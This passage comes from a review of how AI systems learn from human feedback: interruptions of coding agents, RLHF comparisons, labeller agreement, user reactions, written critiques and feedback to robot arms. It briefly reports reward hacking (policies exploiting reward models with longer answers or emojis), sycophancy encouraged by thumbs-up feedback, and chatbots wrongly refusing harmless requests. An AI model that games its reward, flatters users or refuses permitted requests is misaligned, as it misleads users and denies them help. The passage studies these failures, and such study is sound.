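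Pushes and takeovers arrive late for the same reason, but the delay does less harm. A push shows a direction as well as disapproval, and the robot compares whole paths, so the exact moment of the push matters less. Luo and colleagues' method assigns the −1 penalty to the last action before the takeover, even if the mistake came earlier, and relies on reinforcement learning to trace the penalty back to the mistake.

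### Interrupting software agents

The earlier figures on how often users approve and interrupt Claude Code's work come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). If the user doesn't respond, an agent that needs manual approval waits, while one that doesn't need it carries on working.

Answers to approval requests may carry little information, even though approval sounds like a stricter form of oversight than interruption. If someone approves 99 requests out of every 100, each answer has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and it conveys less than that if she clicks without reading. A refusal is far more informative, but it doesn't identify the problem. People who interrupt the system usually type a message explaining what was wrong.

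Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common were these:

| Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

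These figures suggest that the reward in *RLIF* would work poorly here. At least 14 percent of the interruptions came from people who had what they needed, or wanted to do the next part themselves, and another 5 percent came from people who had changed their minds. An agent that learned to avoid all interruptions would be learning partly from those made by satisfied users. It would have to read the users' messages to distinguish these interruptions from corrections.

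Agents can also stop to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. About a third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches. These questions spare the user from having to notice the problem, but they help only if the agent can detect its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

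Counting interruptions doesn't show whether an agent then does what the person asked. *A Signal Contract for Online Language Grounding and Discovery in Decision-Making* (Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) tests part of this in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, where the system receives spoken reports during the run. A language model turns each report into numbers for the system's planner. Some numbers rule out unsafe actions, and others make certain actions or places more attractive. Because the planner never sees the words, the researchers can tell whether a failure came from misunderstanding the report or from bad planning.

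People often correct themselves as they speak, for instance by naming a bank and then saying they meant the bakery. The language model extracted the right information from such messy reports 91 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 36 percent for software that matched text patterns. Using the reports made the simulated missions safer, but efficiency improved only when another component also suggested where to look for information.

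The reports had to fit categories the designers had set in advance, such as hazards, safe zones and victims. Panagopoulos and colleagues also tested short simulated missions, which are much simpler than a long coding session. An agent that has spent half an hour building on a wrong assumption has to understand the new instruction, then find and undo the work that depended on that assumption.

### Watching, and judging in time

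A correction during a task requires someone who is watching, can tell that something is wrong, and can act before it is too late. This was easy in Bajcsy and colleagues' study because each carry lasted 15 seconds and participants had just seen the right path.

Coding agents are harder to correct while they work because few people will watch a screen closely through the longest turns. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. On Anthropic's wider platform, where other companies build their own agents, people appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none.

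Late corrections are less of a problem when somebody can reverse the damage. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of actions on its platform, such as sending an email to a customer, were irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, people may be slower to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent. It argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, and thinks it matters more that people can monitor the agent and step in.

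The number of interventions is a poor guide to whether people are really monitoring an agent. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so the agent had probably improved. Without a separate measure of success, the same fall could equally have been explained by staff no longer watching.

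## Ratings and comparisons of finished work

If the owner can judge a carry after it ends, nobody has to watch the arm while it moves. She can pick the better of two recordings or score each one. Developers of language models have relied heavily on such judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train a policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

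Ratings and comparisons are quick to give, and people can give them on work they couldn't have produced. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Writing a reward function for a backflip is hard, and so is steering a robot's joints through one, but most people can tell which of two attempts is closer to a backflip. On the study's standard tasks, contractors compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer. People judged less than 1 percent of what the systems did in training, and a reward model trained on those judgments scored the rest.

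People can't always recognise good work, either. Kaufmann and colleagues mention the worry that a system may learn to exploit errors in people's judgement. For example, a labeller who can't follow either of two proofs can still pick the one that looks more careful, and training will then reward proofs for how careful they look.

### From a choice to a reward model

Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns paired comparisons into scores. It is the choice model from earlier with two options and β set to 1:

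P(A beats B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Here r is the reward model's score. Only the gap between the two scores matters, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its average loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −log P(the chosen output beats the other)

If the reward model scores the chosen output two points higher than the rejected one, it assigns that choice a probability of 88 percent, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen output two points lower, the probability is 12 percent and the loss is 2.13, so training changes the model much more.

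*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used the same loss for InstructGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gave up to 36 pairs per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, because each answer appeared in several pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

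OpenAI then trained the policy to maximise the average of:

r(x, y) − λ · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the model before this stage. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from π₀. An answer that has become 100 times more likely loses 4.6 × λ points. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that moves too far can produce answers that score well for bad reasons.

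The loss only compares answers to the same prompt, so it wouldn't change if every answer to one prompt scored 100 points higher. Scores for different prompts may therefore not be comparable. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Meta's work to improve the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team looked for difficult prompts by their low average scores, but long conversations scored low whatever their quality, and the method picked four times too many role-play and romantic chats.

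### One choice, several reasons

Suppose a labeller compares two replies to a tenant who has asked about a deposit. She picks the first because its facts are right, even though it is longer and colder than the second. The label records only that she picked the first reply.

A simple reward model with weights for accuracy, length and warmth moves each weight towards whatever the winner had more of. The size of the step depends on how surprising the choice was. If all the weights start at zero and the replies differ by one unit on each quality, they change like this:

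| | Accuracy | Length | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an accurate, long, cold reply wins | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| After an accurate, short, warm reply also wins | +1.12 | −0.12 | +0.12 |

When a rater prefers an answer for its accuracy, her label also trains the model toward that answer's length and tone, which she didn't intend. If she next prefers an accurate answer with the opposite length and tone, the second label mostly cancels that unintended effect. With enough varied comparisons, the model can learn which qualities matter to her, but it needs many labels to learn what she already knew when she gave the first.

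A reward model trained on comparisons can't separate a preference for accuracy from a preference for length if the accurate replies are always the longer ones. Every update then moves the weights on accuracy and length by the same amount, so they stay equal however many comparisons are used. Statisticians call this confounding. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a well-known case from the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Systems trained on it could learn to run to the right instead of learning to get the coin.

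A confounded reward model can look excellent because it predicts new choices correctly as long as the two qualities, here length and accuracy, occur together. Training a policy against it separates them, because the policy can make its answers longer far more easily than it can make them more accurate, and the reward model rewards both equally. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such failures systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that irrelevant features, errors in the labels and a partial view of the situation could each make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong thing. The policy then tended to move towards behaviour unlike anything in the comparisons, with high predicted reward but low true reward.

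Meta had a similar failure with the twelfth version of its chatbot. One reward model, trained on users' conversations, predicted that the new version would win 70.7 percent of comparisons. Another, trained on internal conversations, predicted 43.7 percent. In a week-long test with real users, one measure of engagement barely moved and another fell by 2.9 percent. The version also overused emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two reward models' predictions as a warning, and keep predicted win rates below 65 percent.

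The researchers also filter the pairs they show to labellers, removing those whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis. This stops the reward model from using length as a proxy for quality, but leaves it with little evidence about how to score an unusually long reply. Unwanted behaviour can also come from outside the reward model. When the researchers deleted every emoji from the text it scored, the policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier messages in the chat.

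### How often labellers agree

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that in screening them, OpenAI tended to reject candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. But the screening probably doesn't explain the labellers' rate of agreement, because a second group, which was not screened, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Reward models correctly predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4 percent of the time, about as often as those labellers agreed with one another.

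In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed about 65 percent of the time on the hardest pairs and 80 percent on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95 percent when they discussed the pairs, though discussion can produce conformity as well as better judgement.

Newer agreement figures are not clearly better than these older ones. Annotators in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80 percent of 300 pairs. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people who judged 120 pairs had an agreement score of 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 63 percent of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports that five judges were unanimous on only about a quarter of items. This is less bad than it sounds, because even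 five judges who agreed in pairs as often as InstructGPT's labellers would be unanimous on only about 41 percent of two-way choices, assuming independent errors.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a much higher agreement score, 0.89, for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of over 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 annotators. They calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three were far apart. The score therefore measures how consistent the published data is, which is useful to anyone training on it, but it doesn't estimate how often people agree.

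People are also inconsistent when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged pairs of answers to their own past questions, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time, or 74 percent where they had first called it "much better" and 59 percent where they had said "slightly better". If we ignore ties and assume independent errors, a 68 percent repeat rate means that each judgement matches the person's settled preference about 80 percent of the time, so even a perfect model of that person's preferences would disagree with about one label in five. These figures are rough because they come from only 75 repeated judgements.

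Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels reflect no preference. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harmfulness score of 100, and a reworded version a score of 0. These are extreme cases, but the same person's scores for near-identical or similar items differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of pairs in one dataset and 36 percent in another.

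Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators' errors didn't cancel out over many labels, as random errors partly would. The more consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The link between consistency and higher ratings may be partly arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing the least consistent annotators would lead to better reward models.

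Disagreement can also be legitimate, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that pooling everyone's judgements into one reward hides it. Pooling may also distort what the reward model learns. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text formatting, presumably because the opposing labels cancelled out and left what both sides shared.

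Designers can limit the harm from any one bad label by assuming that people sometimes answer at random. Christiano and colleagues put that chance at 10 percent. Under a plain Bradley-Terry model, if a person picks the option scored five points lower, the choice counts as 148-to-1 evidence that the two scores should be swapped. With the allowance for random answers, no single choice can count for more than 19 to 1.

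Noisy labels seem to be a bigger problem for testing reward models than for training them. Nie and colleagues had three people label each pair, then trained some reward models only on unanimous labels and others on one randomly chosen label per pair. Both kinds reached about 71 percent accuracy on unanimous test pairs, up from 67 percent without this training. On test pairs with a single random label, both scored about 60 percent and hardly differed from the model without this training, so a developer using that test would have seen almost no progress. Nie and colleagues caution that this may not hold for factual accuracy, because their labellers judged how engaging a reply was.

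### Scores against comparisons

A comparison of two terrible answers still produces a winner, and only a score (or an option to reject both, which Wang and colleagues offered) shows that both are terrible. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) adds that ratings can be cheaper to collect, and that the value of a comparison depends heavily on which items the researcher pairs.

People use rating scales in different ways. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5. One annotator gave the highest or lowest score 10 percent of the time and another 81 percent. The annotators' rankings agreed more closely when they compared items than when they rated them. Scales are also coarse. Someone who gives two pieces of work four stars each may still prefer one of them, but ratings show a preference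 only when a boundary between two scores falls between the two. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) proves that, for this reason, fine rankings take more ratings than comparisons, even if people never make mistakes.

Ratings and comparisons can also contradict each other. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score answers from one to seven and, separately, compare the same answers in pairs. They then checked whether the scores and the comparison favored the same answer.

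| Result | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Different winners | 14.2% |

Most of the mismatch between ratings and comparisons comes from ties, which are common on a seven-point scale. But even when neither format produced a tie, the two favored different answers about a third of the time. Ordinary disagreement between people explains only some of this, because GPT-3.5 was inconsistent about as often when it gave both kinds of feedback itself. In one example, people making comparisons preferred the denser answer and found the other dull, while people giving scores marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions.

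The format used for evaluation affects which training method seems to work. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the model trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When people judged by scores, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the model trained on scores. The language models are long out of date, but developers could still be misled if they collect feedback and evaluate the result in the same format.

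Comparisons have their own biases. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested AI judges and found that putting two answers side by side magnified unimportant differences in tone and style.

### Getting more from each judgement

The simplest way for labellers to give more information without writing anything is to rate how strongly they prefer one response to the other. Wang and colleagues' annotators chose among six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other.

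Another option is to mark smaller pieces. If one sentence in a ten-sentence answer is false, marking each sentence shows which one, while a low score for the whole answer does not. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues trained separate reward models for different faults, such as irrelevance, factual errors and missing information, and gave rewards during the answer as well as at the end. This led to better results than a single overall reward on long answers to questions and on avoiding toxic language. Developers could also change a model's behaviour by reweighting the separate rewards. However, detailed labels are expensive to collect, so Bansal and colleagues chose to study simple ratings and rankings.

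Developers of later systems have tried to reduce the work of rating. Meta's annotators mark whether each reply refuses a harmless request and whether it repeats a stock pattern. Wrongful refusals in users' chats fell from over 20 percent to under 5 percent across 15 versions, though much else changed too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people only compare two answers. A language model scores the pair on about a dozen qualities, and a simple formula fitted to people's choices weights those scores. This method correctly predicted 72.8 percent of clear preferences, against an average of 58.8 percent for ready-made reward models. The ready-made models hadn't been trained on this kind of data, so the separate scores don't account for the whole gain.

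In 2018, Basu, Singhal and Dragan proposed a different addition, asking the person which feature decided her choice. In simulation and with real users, the robot learned faster from comparisons combined with these answers than from comparisons alone. The question can also resolve confounding. Suppose every good carry in the recordings keeps the cup upright and avoids the laptop, and every bad one does neither. Comparing them doesn't show the robot which feature she cares about. If she answers "the laptop", the robot has evidence that avoiding the laptop matters to her. However, she can only choose from the features on the robot's list, so if she was thinking of her cat and the list doesn't include it, every available answer is wrong.

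### Thumbs from deployed chatbots

Millions of users could supply free labels by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down, but most replies get no reaction. A user who reacts sees only one answer, so the label is a very coarse score. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used heart emojis instead. Hearts are also rare, but there were enough to train on, their meaning was clear, and they correlated with signs of long-term satisfaction, such as users coming back.

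Nie and colleagues trained models to predict users' reactions and found four biases in them, one of which concerns timing. Users tend to ignore a clarifying question and reward the final answer it made possible, so the models learn to favour long answers over questions. Users also often press thumbs up as they say goodbye, when the chatbot is thanking or flattering them, which can encourage the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. The models' predictions may also reflect a user's good mood earlier in the chat instead of the quality of the latest reply.

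The remaining bias is that some kinds of conversation get more approval than others. Suppose 90 percent of reactions to romantic role-play are positive, but only 50 percent of reactions to image requests are. If the two are equally common, a predictor that uses only the kind of conversation, not the reply, will be right 70 percent of the time.

Users' replies to a chatbot are also a difficult signal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative remarks followed an unsatisfying answer. Training on this feedback improved results on one standard benchmark but not on a harder one.

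Meta trains its chatbots on the best of several candidate replies rather than directly against predicted user reactions. Its system ranks the candidates mainly with a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, with extra scores for the predicted chances of a thumbs up and of the user continuing the chat. This gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the predictors' biases, because the predictors only help to choose among replies it has already written.

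## Written critiques and spoken feedback

A labeller who marks a reply down often knows exactly what is wrong with it. A critique lets her pass that knowledge to the system, which she can't do with only a thumbs-down button or a ten-point scale.

### What a critique adds to a score

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to write to her landlord, who is a week late returning her deposit. The draft starts politely, but the second paragraph threatens court action. She could give the draft 7 out of 10, or she could write, "The second paragraph threatens court, but he hasn't refused to pay yet, so the threat will only make him defensive. Ask him for a payment date instead, and never put legal threats in a first letter."

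A wrong date, a stiff tone or too much detail could also have lowered the draft's score by three points, so the assistant can't tell from the score what to change. It can learn that from the critique, which helps with later letters too.

| What the critique contains | Words that carry it | What the assistant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the fault is | "The second paragraph" | Leave the rest of the letter alone |
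| Why it is a fault | "he hasn't refused to pay yet" | Work out when a threat would be reasonable |
| A repair | "Ask him for a payment date instead" | Fix this draft |
| A rule for other cases | "never put legal threats in a first letter" | Write the next first letter differently |

The score shows how much the fault matters, which the critique does not, since the same two sentences could accompany a 7 or a 3. But turning critiques into scores loses a lot of detail. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one answer that is correct but redundant and another that is compact but full of typos. Both might score 0.8, although they need different corrections.

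### When words save trials

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) work out how much faster a system can learn from comments than from rewards. In their setting, the system acts, receives a comment, and acts again. Every action has a reward, but the system never sees it. The system starts with a set of hypotheses, each a text complete enough to determine the reward of every action. For a film recommender, a hypothesis could be a description of one user's tastes. After each comment, the system discards the hypotheses that don't fit the comments so far.

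Their measure of difficulty is the transfer eluder dimension. In a list of actions the system might try, an action adds something new if two hypotheses can agree with the comments on all the earlier actions and still differ, by more than a small tolerance, about this action's reward. The dimension is the length of the longest list in which every action adds something new. When it is small, a few comments are enough to show which actions are good.

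Xu and colleagues apply this to a problem whose solution is a hidden sequence of steps. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With L steps and S options per step, the difficulty grows as follows, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows with | 5 steps, 10 options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
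| What the first wrong step should have been | L | 5 |
| The full solution | A constant | 1 |

With only the reward, the system has to try whole sequences until one works. If it knows where the first mistake is, it can work out the steps one at a time. Each extra step then adds 10 attempts instead of multiplying the number of attempts by ten, so the total no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps.

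The saving depends on the reward being all or nothing. If the score were the number of correct steps, the system could succeed in at most about 50 attempts by changing one step at a time and keeping whatever raised the score. A language model also rarely searches blindly, because it usually starts with a good idea of what each step should be. The result is best read as explaining why a system learns so little from a pass-or-fail mark on a long task, not as predicting how much a critique will save in practice.

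Xu and colleagues also prove that comments are never harder to learn from than rewards, as long as they distinguish between any two hypotheses at least as well as the rewards would. This all rests on assumptions about how the system interprets feedback:

- The true hypothesis is in the set, and the system can work out what reward each hypothesis implies.
- The system can tell how well a comment on an action fits a given hypothesis. Xu and colleagues call this ability a hypothesis verifier.
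- The comments are unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis fits them at least as well, on average, as any other.

Occasional misunderstandings don't violate the last assumption, but consistent ones do. If the coffee owner says "careful" whenever she wants the arm to slow down, and the robot always interprets the word as "further from the laptop", more comments will increase its confidence in the wrong goal. The first assumption rules out a missing goal, so the theory doesn't cover language that names a feature the system lacks.

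The researchers turned the theory into a method called HELiX, in which a language model proposes several hypotheses and scores possible actions under each. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, HELiX earned more reward in the games Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model following a single line of reasoning. The researchers say it is uncertain how well language models can propose hypotheses that are both varied and consistent with past feedback. The dimension can also overstate a problem's difficulty. If a comment only names the best action, the system can solve the problem at once, but the dimension may be infinite because the rewards of the other actions remain unknown.

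### Rewriting the answer and imitating it

The simplest way to train on a critique is to turn it into a demonstration. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues did this with summaries of Reddit posts in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). Paid annotators read a model's summary and described its most important shortcoming. The model then wrote five revisions, and the researchers prompted it again to choose the one that best incorporated the feedback. Finally, they fine-tuned a model to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

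In training on up to 5,000 posts, the summaries improved steadily as the number of critiques grew. Training on critiques worked as well as or better than fine-tuning on human-written summaries. Critiques and comparisons worked better together than either did alone. When a reward model trained on comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries from the critique-trained model, evaluators preferred the result to a human summary 50.8 percent of the time.

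The method was limited by how well models of the time could follow a critique. In a test that asked them to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 percent of the time, and smaller versions did so less than 9 percent of the time. Choosing among the revisions was also hard. The model's choice beat a random one in 56 percent of comparisons, while the longest revision did so in 65 percent. These models are obsolete, but any error in writing or choosing a revision still becomes part of the demonstration.

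### Putting the critique in the prompt

Luo and colleagues leave out the revision. They train a model to produce an answer when its prompt contains the question and the critique which that answer received. Good and bad answers are both useful, because each comes with a critique that fits it. Afterwards, the user puts a favourable critique in the prompt, and the model produces the kind of answer that would earn it. In the ideal case:

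P(answer | question, critique) ∝ P(answer | question) · P(critique | question, answer)

The first factor is how likely the original model was to give the answer, and the second is how likely the answer was to attract that critique. A second stage of training corrects the model's mistakes. The model answers with a favourable critique in the prompt, receives a new critique of its answer, and trains on the answer paired with the new critique.

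A model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the critiques and also scored each answer. The scores allowed a direct comparison with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the original model averaged 27.0 percent, compared with 38.7 percent for the model trained on critiques and 38.4 percent for the model trained on the scores with GRPO.

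Critiques and scores tied. Mathematics may be a poor place to look for an advantage from critiques, since correctness is most of what matters about an answer and a score conveys that well. But the model did learn what the critiques meant. On one benchmark, it got 68.5 percent right with a favourable critique in its prompt and 17.1 percent with a hostile one. When the critique mentioned superfluous code, 74.3 percent of its answers contained code, compared with 22.7 percent with the favourable critique.

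### Teaching the model to do without the critique

Models often improve an answer after reading a critique of it, but they have no critique to read when they answer the next question. Several methods from 2026 address this through self-distillation, which uses the model with the critique as a teacher for the same model without it.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests methods including one in which the model answers, reads a critique and answers again. Training then makes the second answer more or less likely as a response to the original question, by an amount that depends on how its reward compares with the average reward of the first answers. Suppose two of eight first answers are right, and after critiques all eight second answers are. Each second answer's reward is then 0.75 above the first answers' average,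 so the model learns from all of them. If the second answers were compared only with one another, the model would learn nothing, because they are all equally good.

The other method trains the model to predict the critique as well as to earn reward. The model learns to recognise what a critic would object to, without having to copy a revision. Llama 3.1 8B was the student, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The table gives results on the first attempt, without a critique.

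| Task | Before training | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| MATH500, a mathematics benchmark | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing, out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts, with the critique in between, did no better on the puzzles than GRPO without critiques (35.2 percent). The model had learned to use critiques but not to solve the puzzles well without them. Replacing the critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct also made learning from revisions less effective, so the content of the critiques mattered. Some of that content probably came from the larger model's skill at the puzzles, so a person who couldn't solve one would have had trouble writing an equally useful critique.

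Other versions of self-distillation grade every token, as Thinking Machines' on-policy distillation does, but the teacher is the student model itself with extra information in its prompt. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared two kinds of extra information. Giving the teacher another model's step-by-step critique of the student's reasoning led to results 5.27 points better than giving it a correct reference solution, and 16.11 points better than GRPO with a right-or-wrong mark.

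In the hidden-sequence problem, the full solution was the best feedback, but the system only had to find that one solution. A language model has to get better at problems it hasn't seen. Kara and Ersoy argue that a reference solution differs from the student's in wording and often in approach, so it pushes the student to change every token, even in steps that were already right, while a critique leaves those steps alone.

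*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) compares the effects of giving a teacher model a reference solution and giving it a critique. With a reference solution in its prompt, the teacher reacted to the student's errors much as it did to the rest of the student's work. With a critique, it reacted specifically at the errors. The paper also divides a critique into a quotation that locates the faulty step and a reason that explains the fault. The model's critiques of its own work produced most of the gain over GRPO that the best critiques did.

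The choice of critic can affect whether a model keeps its existing abilities. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) compared critiques written by GPT-5 mini with critiques written by the student model itself. One change to the training objective made the student lose some of its existing abilities when GPT-5 mini was the critic, but at the best settings it caused no such loss when the student critiqued itself.

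*A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation, lists human critiques as a possible source of feedback alongside compiler errors and failed software tests. But models wrote the critiques in all of these 2025 and 2026 experiments on language models. The experiments show that a model can learn a great deal from a good critique. They did not test whether people would write equally good ones, and most of the evidence on that comes from studies of teaching.

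### Instructions and descriptions

"Go round the left side of the laptop" tells a robot what to do now. "Keep drinks away from electronics" tells it what its owner cares about. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, argue that the better choice depends on how long the listener will act alone. If it will act H times before anyone speaks to it again, a helpful speaker chooses the remark with the highest value of:

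(1/H) · reward on the present task + (1 − 1/H) · expected reward on a later task

When H is 1, only the present task counts, and an instruction is hard to improve on. When H is 4, later tasks carry three-quarters of the weight. An instruction may be useless for those tasks because the action it names may not be available, but a description still applies. By the same logic, descriptions should suit a coding agent that works for half an hour between messages, or a recommender feed that follows a standing text prompt.

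To test whether people talk this way, the researchers asked 99 participants to advise tourists who were picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value depended on its colour and pattern. Each tourist would visit one patch that the participant could see and zero, one or three patches that nobody had seen. Participants chose from menus of instructions ("take the spotted red one") and descriptions ("spots are worth +1"). Nearly all participants used both, favouring instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible patch and descriptions otherwise.

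The researchers then fed the 2,772 pieces of advice to simulated listeners and measured the average reward each earned on later patches.

| How the listener interpreted the advice | Average later reward |
|---|---|
| Literally | 0.79 |
| Assuming a fixed number of patches | 0.83 or 0.91, depending on the number |
| Working out from the advice how far ahead the speaker was thinking | 0.94 |

The best listener took an instruction as a sign that the speaker was thinking mostly about the patch in front of her, and a description as a sign that she meant something more general. It therefore drew only cautious conclusions about other patches from instructions. Participants also tended to choose true descriptions, even when an exaggerated one would have steered a literal listener better. Sumers and colleagues point out that a listener that assumes honesty could therefore infer more than theirs did.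 But the menus listed every relevant feature and the listeners knew what each word meant, which is much easier than interpreting unrestricted speech.

### Showing and telling

A person can also demonstrate what she wants instead of describing it. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired teachers with learners in a game where the learner had eight seconds to collect valuable objects and avoid harmful ones. Only the teacher knew which were which. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent messages or replayed the level while the learner watched.

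Across 208 teacher-learner pairs, language conveyed the rule better than demonstrations did, and its advantage grew as the rule became more complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to infer a rule that was too simple. For example, someone who sees a teacher pick up mostly triangles may conclude that all triangles are good, although the real rule also depends on colour. For the harder rules, teachers found demonstrating easy, but learners found it difficult to learn from the demonstrations.

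The advantage of language disappeared when the teacher couldn't see the objects' shapes and colours. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, some teachers saw only which objects were valuable. They had to write things like "the top two on the left are bad", which was little help in the next round. Demonstrations worked as well as before. An earlier study, by Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, had found the same pattern in 164 pairs. It gave these average scores:

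| | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the features didn't raise the average score. People who criticise an AI system may be in a similar position to these teachers, because they usually don't know which features of the situation it can detect.

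*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar trade-off between artificial agents that had to invent their own signals. Demonstrations worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones. All these studies used rules that can be stated in a sentence. In their study of human pairs, Sumers, Ho and colleagues note that demonstration is common in dance, cooking and sport. It may also suit writing style, since Shaikh and colleagues found four sample emails more useful than a prompt.

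### Remarks to a robot arm

In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested typed remarks directly against comparisons. Their robot had to take a spoon from a hook above a stove without hitting a pan. The person watched one attempt and typed a correction, such as "move farther from the stove".

The robot first learned what such phrases mean. The researchers collected pairs of trajectories with sentences that described how the second differed from the first, and trained a neural network to represent each trajectory as a point and each sentence as a direction. Adding the direction for "farther from the stove" to the point for the last attempt gives the point for an imaginary attempt that is the same but farther away. The robot then learns from two kinds of comparison:

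- The person prefers the imaginary attempt to the real one.
- She prefers it to the attempts that other remarks would have produced. She could have asked for more speed but mentioned the stove, so the distance probably mattered more to her.

The second kind lets one remark produce many comparisons without further work from her.

Ten people taught the robot both ways, giving 20 pieces of feedback each time and rating its best attempt after every five. The robot that learned from remarks earned higher ratings over the session (p < 0.05). People also scored the experience 23.9 percent higher on average in a survey afterwards.

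| Participants who found the method | Remarks | Comparisons |
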